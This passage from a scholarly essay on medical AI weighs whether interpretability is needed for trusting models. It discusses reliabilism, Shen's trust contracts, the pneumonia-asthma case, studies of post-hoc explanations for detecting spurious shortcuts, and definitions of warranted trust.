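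Someone who relies on tests could reply that Wu and Zhang drew the wrong conclusion from their test. At most, the test showed that the network could separate two groups of photos in one collection. The labels recorded who had been convicted or was wanted by the police, which isn't quite the same as who had committed crimes, and photos from other sources might have given a much worse result. These criticisms are fair, but we can make them only because we know something about crime and photography. We need such knowledge to decide what a test shows, even if we don't need to see inside the network.

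Durán also holds that a system may be reliable in one place but not another. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, but notes reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors.

The theory's main weakness is that it has no rule for combining the indicators. Durán acknowledges that they may conflict and that he has not settled their order or weight. If the X-ray model passed its validation tests but the hospital's experts thought its approach made no sense, the hospital could not use computational reliabilism to decide whether to trust the model. London's programme is less ambitious philosophically, but its instructions are clearer.

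### What reliability leaves open

Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor needs a justified belief in a model's output before acting on it, but that this belief is not enough to justify acting. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do. More accuracy might make the choice easier, but someone would still have to decide how much risk of each kind is acceptable.

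Véliz and colleagues doubt that facts and values separate so neatly. A model that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain judgements about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If doctor and patient can't see the basis for the recommendation, they may not notice that someone else has made this choice for them. Durán and Jongsma had partly anticipated this worry, which they attribute to a lack of choice rather than to opacity. They suggest that a system should rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects. But any ranking reflects some view of what counts as better. The patient would need to know what goal the developers gave the system, and the developers could disclose that without anyone having to understand its parameters.

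Another objection is that reliability can lapse. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that judges the severity of cancers and has learned that patients from a certain area tend to have worse ones. It is right, because there is a toxic factory nearby. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model may go on treating cancers from that area as more severe than they are, leading surgeons to remove tumours that would never have caused harm.

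The hospital might not find out, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can see how it would have developed. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment, not the indicators Durán and Jongsma describe. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a model's reliability needs to be established only once. It is less serious for London, who asks for trials and continuing audits, but an audit would have to do more than compare the model's outputs with the doctors' later diagnoses, since the model may have influenced those diagnoses.

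Véliz and colleagues also worry about automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a computer's advice is. They leave it to experiments to determine whether transparency might give some protection. Finally, they point to an apparent contradiction. Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but elsewhere in their article they propose transparency as an additional indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. If they mean the second statement literally, they concede most of what defenders of interpretability want.

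In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe computational reliabilism as a real alternative to transparency that does not require looking inside the algorithm. This suggests that they did not mean the word "necessary" literally, though they don't discuss the sentence. They stress that their list of indicators can be extended, for example with measures of a model's uncertainty. They agree that it is an open question what role black-box models should have in medical work. They answer the worry about overreliance by calling for better training, so that doctors can at least judge whether an output is reasonable, understand the input data and their quality, and notice when their own skills are declining. They do not mention the factory.

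Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares reliabilism with post-hoc explanation and models that are interpretable by design, and finds the last most promising for medicine. He thinks opacity matters insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work on new patients, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with a model's help. Both reasons are practical, and a trial could in principle test whether an interpretable model does better on either count.

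### Shen's proof

Shen goes further than London or Durán and tries to prove that people can evaluate trust without interpretability. He starts with a precise account of what trusting a model involves.

He says trust means little until we specify what we trust the model to do. He calls this specification a trust contract, and it consists of the kinds of cases the model will face, one or more tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule for what counts as success. For the hospital, the cases might be all the chest X-rays its emergency department takes next year. The tasks might measure sensitivity and specificity, with success defined as at least 90% on both. Other contracts could concern fairness, privacy or how long the model takes to run.

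The evidence comes in what Shen calls behaviour certificates, which pair evidence with a conclusion about how the model behaves. One example is a held-out test, where the score is the evidence and the conclusion is how well the model should perform on similar cases. Another is a mathematical proof about the model's design, such as a proof that shuffling the order of a network's inputs never changes its output. Shen suggests rating certificates from 1 to 5 on whether the conclusion follows, whether it is relevant to the contract, and whether people can understand it. A proof might get 5 for correctness but 1 or 2 for relevance, while a held-out test might get 4 for both.

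The model's trustworthiness is then the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the certificates:

P(*S*(*f*, *T*, *D*) = 1 | *B*)

Here *f* is the model, *T* the set of tasks, *D* the distribution of cases and *B* the available certificates. *S* equals 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The probability is partly subjective, so a developer and a doctor who have seen different evidence may reasonably disagree about it. Interpretability matters only if it leads to a certificate that changes this probability.

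Shen next sets out a ladder of access to a model. The examples from the hospital are added here.

| Level | Access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware of the model | A patient who doesn't know that software sorted her X-ray |
| 1 | Aware of the model, but with limited ability to run it | A doctor who sees its output for her own patients |
| 2 | Can run it at will on any data, but not see inside | Engineers testing a vendor's sealed software |
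| 3 | Can run it at will and understand how it works | Engineers using a small decision tree |

The proof itself is short:

1. To evaluate trust in a model is to estimate the probability that it will fulfil its contract.
2. To estimate this probability, it is enough to be able to run the model on any task and any data.
3. People with level 2 access can do that, so level 2 is sufficient.
4. Interpretability comes only at level 3, so it is not necessary.

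This avoids the mistake in Lipton's version. Shen concludes that interpretability isn't necessary for trust, and does not claim that it serves no purpose.

Shen also argues that understanding a model is usually not enough without running it. Programmers can trust a very simple program after reading the code, but they test anything complicated, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about bugs in code that he had proved correct but not tried. Computer scientists have also shown that some questions about what a program will do can only be answered by running it. The title of Shen's paper calls the ability to run a model necessary for trust, but in the text he claims this only for "many real problems".

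### What the proof assumes

The argument depends on its second step, which is true only if people can run the right tests. Someone with level 2 access to the X-ray model can get its output for any image. To get the correct diagnosis, they have to pay radiologists or wait to see what happens to the patient. They also can't get next year's X-rays. Shen recognises this, and distinguishes between estimating performance from samples of the cases the contract covers and inferring it from other evidence when no such samples are available. Inferring performance from other evidence requires assumptions about how the available cases resemble future ones, and running the model more times won't supply those assumptions.

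Verifying some contracts would also take more testing than is practical. A hospital might want a model that never clears a patient with a collapsed lung. Three thousand successes in a row would show only that failures are probably rarer than one in 1,000. To prove by testing alone that the model never fails, engineers would have to run every possible image, and there are 2^400 possible black-and-white images of just 20 by 20 pixels, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers could sometimes prove such a guarantee from the model's design, which requires knowing how the model was built but not necessarily what it has learned.

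Shen concedes that evaluating trust with level 2 access alone may take "enormous effort" in practice. So the proof shows only that interpretability is unnecessary for someone who can run unlimited tests. It can't help a hospital with a fixed budget decide whether to spend its next £50,000 on more test cases or on inspecting the model.

The proof also requires a well-defined contract. Shen's tasks are computable functions of the model's behaviour, so a requirement that nobody can express as a calculation doesn't qualify. He admits that ethical requirements are hard to express this way, and that some people favour interpretability for that reason. He answers that we should work harder at stating what we want. He is probably right that vague demands make bad contracts, and developers who choose their criteria only after seeing the model can easily talk themselves into accepting it. But the hospital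 has to make decisions in the meantime. Shen also allows that someone may see from how a model works that it is unfair, and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates.

Shen concedes two further points in favour of interpretability. First, it saves data, because a person who understands how a model works can think of realistic cases on which it would fail without first collecting thousands of examples. Second, interpretability is at its strongest when it reveals faults. In his example, researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, because the pictures of sauce in its training data often included a spoon. They could conclude that it would probably miss sauce without a spoon and mistake other pictures with spoons for sauce.

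This would be hard to learn from a score. Suppose a shortcut causes the X-ray model to fail on one patient in 1,000. A test on 3,000 patients would include about three such failures on average, but a model with 92% accuracy would make about 240 errors in all, and nothing would show that those three had a common cause. Once somebody suspects the shortcut, a few dozen well-chosen images might be enough to confirm it.

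Shen thinks that interpretability is much less useful for showing that a model will succeed. He believes that even dozens of signs that a model has learned sensible things would not replace a test, so interpretability's main role is to lower trust that is too high. The difference is real, but he overstates it, because the hospital's engineers had good reason to become more confident when their inspection found no shortcut. How much an inspection can raise trust depends on how often it finds faults that are really there.

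## The view that interpretability shows faults that test scores miss

Many defenders of interpretability accept that trusting a model means being confident that it will perform well, but they disagree with Lipton about how much of that confidence a test score can provide. A score is evidence about cases like those in the test, but the hospital also wants to know how its X-ray model will do on next year's patients, or with a new scanner. Engineers who know what the model relies on can ask whether those features will still be a good guide in the new conditions. Even Shen, who denies that trust requires interpretability, accepts that interpretability is especially useful for revealing where a model will fail.

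### Two hospitals

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two X-ray models. Its radiographers put a small letter in the corner of images from the chest ward, where most of the pneumonia patients are. Model A has learned to answer "pneumonia" when the letter is there and "clear" when it isn't, which is right for about 95% of the test images. Model B has learned to recognise the disease itself, and is right for 93% of ill patients and 93% of healthy ones. (These numbers are invented.) A therefore scores two points higher than B on the held-out test.

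A second hospital now wants to use one of the models. Half of the patients it X-rays have pneumonia. Its radiographers also put a letter on some images, but for reasons that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. If a share *m* of the images have the letter, A is right about the ill patients who have it and the healthy patients who don't:

accuracy of A = ½ × *m* + ½ × (1 − *m*) = ½

A is therefore right half the time, however common the letter is, while B is still right 93% of the time. A bigger test at the first hospital would only have made the engineers more certain that A was the better model, without revealing A's fault.

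Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this with their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism. They compared it with a second version, trained after someone had removed many of the words that were useful only in that collection of posts. They tested both on 1,638 web pages from elsewhere, half on each subject, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Test from the original source | New source |
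|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 95% | 50% |
| Model B (invented) | 93% | 93% |
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the first column would have picked the worse classifier, which did little better than guessing on the new pages.

A saliency map of model A would show a bright spot over the letter and nothing over the lungs. An engineer who knew why the letters were there would reject the model. But a test at the second hospital would also reveal the fault. It would measure how much accuracy A loses, which the map can't, and it might catch faults that nobody would recognise on a map. If the second hospital has labelled X-rays to share, the engineers should run the test.

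Often the engineers cannot run such a test. The second hospital may have no labelled images, or privacy rules may stop it from sharing them. Or the change may not have happened yet, for example if the first hospital will reorganise its wards next year. Even when the engineers can run a test, they may choose a hospital that marks its chest ward in the same way, and A will pass again.

Engineers who already suspect that the model relies on the letter can check more simply, by pasting it onto X-rays of healthy patients and seeing whether the output changes. They need to run the model to do this, but they don't need to understand it. Tests like this can therefore catch most shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Interpretability adds something further if it leads people to shortcuts that nobody had thought of.

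### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known example is the pneumonia model that Lipton mentioned, which rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues gave the full account in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, a network reached an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

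The project was also trying a method that learned readable rules but was less accurate than the networks. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalled that this method produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthma a serious risk and often sent these patients straight to intensive care. The patients also probably noticed trouble breathing sooner than other people would. They got such fast and aggressive treatment that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

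A test would not have caught this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that among those with asthma, 5% die if they go to intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home. A model that predicts 5% for patients with asthma will be right on the held-out test. It will also be right at a second hospital where doctors send these patients to intensive care, and even in a silent trial, where doctors ignore the model's predictions for new patients. The prediction becomes wrong only when a hospital acts on it and sends the patients home, so using the model would itself cause the distribution shift.

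Researchers had no acceptable second test for this fault, because measuring it directly would have meant keeping some patients with asthma out of hospital and counting the deaths. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care to collect better data.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based method had learned it from the data, though nobody had confirmed this by looking inside a network. They knew several ways to fix that pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home. So they chose logistic regression instead. It had learned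 the same thing about asthma, but they could find the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a newer kind of model that is accurate but still readable:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* records whether the patient died, E[*y*] is the predicted chance of death, and *g* converts that chance to a scale on which contributions can be added. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for a single input, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. A doctor can see from the age curve how much being 85 adds to the risk score. This model's area under the curve was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a black-box method that averages many decision trees.

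The new model had also learned the asthma pattern. Its curves showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The reason is probably again that such patients tend to get care earlier. He believes the old networks had learned these patterns too, and that the team missed them because the rule-based method never produced a rule about them. If so, the team was right to worry about what else the networks had learned.

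London, who wants hospitals to rely on careful testing, instead sees the case as another reason to use a model only for the decisions on which they have validated it. In his view, the model was not biased if its task was to predict who would die under standard care. A hospital could use such predictions to find patients who need more than standard care. But the model was unsuited to deciding who could safely go without that care, because the data included too little about how doctors had treated each patient. London argues that with fuller treatment records, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He also warns that readable models may lead people to mistake associations for causes.

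Caruana agrees with much of this. He notes that an insurer setting prices would want a model that included the asthma pattern, and that whether a model is correct depends on its intended use. The two differ over how a team discovers that its data don't suit its purpose. If someone had asked at the start how treatment affected the death rates, the team could have avoided the problem without reading any model. But that question is much easier to think of after seeing the rule, and Caruana's account suggests that nobody raised it before then, even though doctors attended the project's meetings.

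Validation for the intended use would eventually have exposed the fault, but only through the deaths of patients whom the model had sent home. Reading the rule exposed it without putting patients at risk. London's approach is better for repairing the fault. Editing a model by hand removes only the patterns that someone has noticed, and the editor can't learn the correct weight for asthma from the data. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the records wouldn't solve the problem either, because other inputs, such as wheezing, may reveal which patients have it.

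### Spotting a shortcut in an explanation

The pneumonia model was simple enough for people to read directly. For a neural network, they would normally need post-hoc explanations. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early and much-cited experiment on whether these explanations help people notice a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

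The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues first showed them ten photographs with the classifier's outputs, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. The classifier was correct on eight photographs, but it misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers then showed the students the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the parts of each image that led to the output, and asked the questions again.

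| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly made the snow easier to notice. However, the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and it did not test whether explanations would also have lowered trust in a good classifier. The task was also fairly easy, because anyone can recognise snow and the two mistakes pointed to it so plainly that 12 students had mentioned it without seeing any explanation.

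Two of their other experiments are closer to the problem of the two hospitals. In one, they showed explanations of the two religion classifiers to people recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw six documents, with up to six highlighted words in each, and was asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, although the other classifier had the higher test score.

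In the last experiment, online workers looked at explanations of the worse classifier and marked words that it shouldn't be using. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted those words, retrained the classifier, and repeated this twice with new workers. The process took just under 11 minutes of human work per classifier, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the outside web pages, which the workers didn't know existed. This is good evidence that inspection can sometimes replace a second test, and here it also led to a repair. Looking at a model's mistakes may not be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people examined many mistakes on the same collection of posts without noticing anything wrong with it.

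But the religion classifiers had an obvious fault, since even an untrained person who sees "Posting" highlighted as evidence of atheism can tell that something is wrong. Medical shortcuts can be harder to see. For example, a 2019 study by Badgeley and colleagues found that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on which type of scanner had taken the image.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

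Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of whether post-hoc explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on a hospital's tag in the image. They ask whether she could discover this from explanations.

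To have a known right answer, Adebayo and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a signal to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the network had to estimate the patient's stage of growth, and every child below puberty got a tag reading "MGH". Other networks got a pattern of stripes or a slightly blurred background. They then checked that each network had taken the bait by calculating a score:

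spurious score = P(output is class *j* after adding the signal | output was not class *j* before)

Here *j* is the class that had the signal in training. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and networks that scored below 0.1 for every signal counted as normal. This score is the paste-on test from the two hospitals. Someone can calculate it without any explanation of the network, but only if they already know which signal to add.

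Adebayo and colleagues tried three types of explanation, which were saliency maps, concept methods and training-image methods. Concept methods measure how much an output depends on something a person has named in advance, such as a clinical sign or a tag. Training-image methods list the training images that most influenced an output.

When the researchers knew about the shortcut and it was easy to see, saliency maps could reveal it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the signal, using a similarity score. Two random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is high. For the tag on hand X-rays, four kinds of saliency map scored between 0.65 and 0.81. The maps could not reliably show that a network relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

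They simulated an unknown shortcut by examining only images without the signal, and found that none of the methods could conclusively reveal the problem. This is partly due to the setup, since a saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The engineers testing model A would probably have a better chance of finding the problem, because many of their test images have the letter on them. The simulation better fits rare shortcuts, which also lower test scores the least.

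Saliency maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag even when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the simplest kind of map matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright tag on such a map was therefore weak evidence that the network relied on it.

False alarms also change the earlier calculation about the hospital's engineers, who thought there was a 20% chance that their model used a shortcut. Their inspection found 70% of shortcuts and never reported one that wasn't there, so a clean result reduced the chance to about 7%. Suppose that it also raises a false alarm for 40% of sound models. The chance of a shortcut then becomes

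after an alarm: (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 30%

after a clean result: (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 11%

The inspection still provides some evidence, but an alarm is now more likely to be false than true. If sound models set off the alarm as often as faulty ones, the engineers would learn nothing from the inspection.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants looked at a classifier of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

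| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the faulty model, and that with a warning, only the concept method did. This is fair, but the explanations had some effect. Without a warning, people who saw an explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw none. People who saw saliency maps or concepts still rated the normal model 4, so these explanations helped them tell the two models apart slightly. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily go ahead with a model that its engineers felt neutral about.

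The result for concepts is also less helpful than it looks, because a concept method can only test concepts that someone has thought to include. An engineer who has thought of the tag could test for it by pasting it onto some images. Auditing a language model for faults that nobody has described yet is difficult for the same reason.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score and compare every type of explanation on this task. The two findings may be compatible, because an explanation can contain enough information to distinguish a faulty model from a sound one even if a person can't see the difference. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with people is better evidence of what an engineer would notice.

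### Who checks the explanation?

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether to believe the X-ray model, and a second program draws her a saliency map. Durán and Jongsma argue that the map doesn't settle the question. To justify believing that it shows what the model did, she would have to know that the second program represents the model correctly. But that program may be as opaque as the model, and it might leave out important variables or group things together in a misleading way. If she used a third program to explain the second, she would face the same question again.

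This objection is weaker than it seems, because Durán and Jongsma's own reliabilism offers a way to stop the regress. If evidence of reliability can justify trust in an opaque X-ray model, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation program. Researchers can test such a program on models whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. The results for unknown shortcuts are much worse, so a hospital would need to know how reliable an explanation method is for its specific task.

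Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the stronger claim that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and we could use it instead. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere.

Even an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model may be unfaithful, because it may compute them in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS's scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that used race could have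 reproduced many of COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Saliency maps may also reveal too little. In Rudin's example, the map explaining why an image might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

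Rudin's argument about perfect faithfulness rules out a simple and complete account of a complicated model, but not a true partial one. "The output changes when we remove the letter" is enough reason to reject model A, even though it leaves out almost everything about the model. Rudin also argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, we can trust neither the explanations nor the model. This standard is too strict, because it would also mean that nobody could rely on an X-ray model that was right 92% of the time.

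### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes building models that people can understand. Such a model is its own explanation, so there is no second program whose faithfulness must be checked. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from a person's age, sex and number of past offences. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of these entries, then 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%, of the forms will contain at least one error. A test on carefully checked records would not reveal this problem, and a model with three or four inputs largely avoids it.

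She also thinks readable models can end up more accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy data that included cable records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved performance much more by reading the models and correcting the mistakes they found in the data and in their own assumptions. If this is typical, a team that compares finished models on a fixed data set will underestimate the value of interpretability.

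The additive model of Caruana and colleagues supports Rudin's case, since it was at least as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with. But its inputs were things like age and heart rate, which mean something to a doctor, unlike a single pixel of an X-ray. Rudin believes developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, though she accepts that it is much harder to say what interpretability means there. Her advice for the hospital's X-ray model is more a direction for research than a method the engineers could use now.

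People can also miss the faults of a readable model. The logistic regression from the 1990s contained the asthma pattern too, as a negative weight among many others. In Caruana's account, people asked the doctors about the pattern because they saw it written as a rule in plain words.

### A more modest defence of post-hoc explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) concede much of the criticism of post-hoc explanations in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*. They accept that these explanations only approximate what a model does and may not reliably detect shortcuts, but argue that the explanations can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and we rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their conclusions.

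Their most relevant argument for a hospital facing distribution shift draws on a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the model, even if the explanation doesn't accurately describe its calculations. She might foresee that it will do badly on patients from another hospital. But she could do so only for changes she thought to consider, so she would not foresee failures caused by a shortcut that nobody suspects.

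They also cite a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists who had saliency maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. This could make a hospital's diagnoses more accurate even if the maps never revealed a shortcut. Some of the other benefits they describe don't depend on faithful explanations. For example, they suggest combining explanations with information about who designed the system, what data it was trained on and where it is known to fail, all of which a doctor could learn about a black box.

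Critics say that post-hoc explanations may be biased and make people overconfident. Hatherley and colleagues answer that human explanations have the same faults and that medicine relies on them regardless. The comparison is reasonable when a doctor is deciding whether to accept one diagnosis, because she can check the explanation against the patient. It is less reassuring when a hospital is deciding whether to buy a model, because a misleading explanation could lead it to choose a poor one and use it on many patients. Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that explanations are enough on their own. They also want hospitals to introduce AI cautiously and reversibly, and to keep monitoring how well it works on new patients.

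## What trust might mean besides expected performance

A hospital may know exactly how well its X-ray model performs and still have doctors who say they don't trust it. Some may simply feel uneasy. Others may want to know whether they can stop double-checking the model, or who will answer for its mistakes. "Trust" can have several clear meanings, and some of them may give people a reason to want interpretable models even if others don't. The word's ambiguity is therefore not enough to rule out trust as a reason for interpretability research, as a critic might argue.

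### Trust as a feeling of ease

In the loosest sense, a doctor trusts a model if she feels comfortable using it. An explanation might make her comfortable, and adoption may depend on that comfort. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* gives adoption as one of two reasons for AI systems to provide explanations. It cites research in which explanations increased people's trust in a system and their willingness to rely on it.

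The same article goes too far in treating explanations as necessary for adoption. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments about medical AI, quotes writers on both sides. One asks how we can trust our lives to decisions whose pathways are "unknown and impenetrable". Another says that patients trust technology if their doctors recommend it. If so, a patient may be at ease with a model that neither she nor her doctor understands.

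Some users may already be too much at ease with machines. Shen cites research suggesting that we often start with an optimistic faith in automation and only later judge it by its performance, whereas we tend to look for reliability in other people before we put faith in them.

The main objection to using interpretability to reassure people is that even an incorrect saliency map might reassure them. Defenders can reply that doctors may otherwise leave a good model unused, but reassuring doctors helps patients only if the model does better than the doctors do alone.

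Suppose that doctors working alone are right 85% of the time, and that attractive explanations persuade them to follow the model in 90% of cases instead of 50%. If there is no pattern to the cases in which they follow it, then

change in the doctors' accuracy = 0.4 × (the model's accuracy − 85%)

With a model that is right 95% of the time, the explanations add 4 percentage points. With one that is right 75% of the time, they take 4 points away, and the doctors may feel equally comfortable in both cases. (These numbers are invented.)

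The reply therefore holds only for a hospital that already knows from other evidence, such as a trial, that its model is good. Even that hospital needs explanations that persuade its doctors, and those explanations may not help them understand the model.

### Trust that depends on the model

Lipton's challenge would be hard to answer if trust were just a performance score or a feeling. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers a different definition, which starts from vulnerability. People can trust a model only if something could go wrong for them and they know it. A bank officer who uses a credit-scoring model risks lending to someone who will default. The applicant risks a refusal, or a higher interest rate than she deserves. A doctor who can easily see a broken rib on an X-ray takes no such risk when a model agrees with her, so trust isn't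 involved.

This condition rules out much research. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven text datasets that researchers commonly use to study interpretable language models. They judged that only two or three involved tasks laborious enough for people to depend on a model's help and serious enough for a mistake to matter. In their view, an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

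The next part of the definition is a contract that states what the person trusts the model to do, an idea that Shen later developed. Jacovi and colleagues suggest basing contracts on the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and just as sure that it would crash on long ones, so it would make little sense to ask how much he trusted it overall.

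A person then trusts a model to keep a contract if she believes that it can keep it and accepts the risk of acting on its outputs. Her trust is warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract is what causes it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest a way to check this:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again.

Suppose engineers test a model with two groups of doctors, using old X-rays so that no patient is at risk. One group sees only the model's polished interface, and the other sees a running count of its mistakes. Both groups rate their trust in the model at 8 out of 10. The engineers then damage the model without telling the doctors, and its accuracy falls from 92% to 70%. A week later, the first group still rates its trust at 8, but the second group rates it at 4. The first group's trust was unwarranted from the start,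 even though the model was accurate enough to merit it then, because that trust didn't depend on the model's accuracy.

Warranted trust is an attitude, so a hospital can't create it by publishing a score that its doctors ignore. But it also has to depend on facts about the model, so a questionnaire about the doctors' feelings can't show that their trust is warranted. Under this definition, an explanation can also succeed by lowering trust. Jacovi and colleagues say that interpretability research should aim for warranted distrust of bad models as well as warranted trust in good ones. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* likewise holds that people should trust explanations only if that trust is warranted, since explanations also come from algorithms.

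The definition is stricter than some everyday uses of "warranted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for example by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, meaning that its object is trustworthy. A hospital might test a poor model carefully and still approve it through bad luck. Its doctors' trust in the model would be justified but not well-grounded, so Jacovi and colleagues would call it unwarranted.

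### Reasoning and behaviour as sources of trust

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways for a model to earn warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from its reasoning, and extrinsic trust from its observed behaviour. We might trust a doctor because she supports her diagnosis with respected studies, or because her past diagnoses have usually been right.

Intrinsic trust requires a person to understand how the model actually reached its output and to find that this reasoning matches what she already believes good reasoning looks like. A small decision tree for a specialist task may meet only the first requirement, because someone without the specialist's knowledge can follow every branch but can't tell whether the questions are sensible. Judging a model's reasoning doesn't always take much expertise, though. Almost anyone can tell that a model shouldn't judge a text by the number of commas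 in it.

Extrinsic trust is in effect trust in an evaluation. The evidence might be a test set, the model's record in use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model. This evidence supports trust only if the labels are correct, there is little distribution shift, and passing the test shows that the model can meet the contract.

Either kind of evidence can produce warranted trust, so interpretability isn't necessary for it. Jacovi and colleagues say that explanation seems "uniquely positioned" to give general users intrinsic trust. This is true almost by definition, because intrinsic trust comes from seeing how a model reasons. People also need intrinsic trust when, for example, the assumptions behind the evaluation fail, as they would have for the pneumonia model once a hospital used it.

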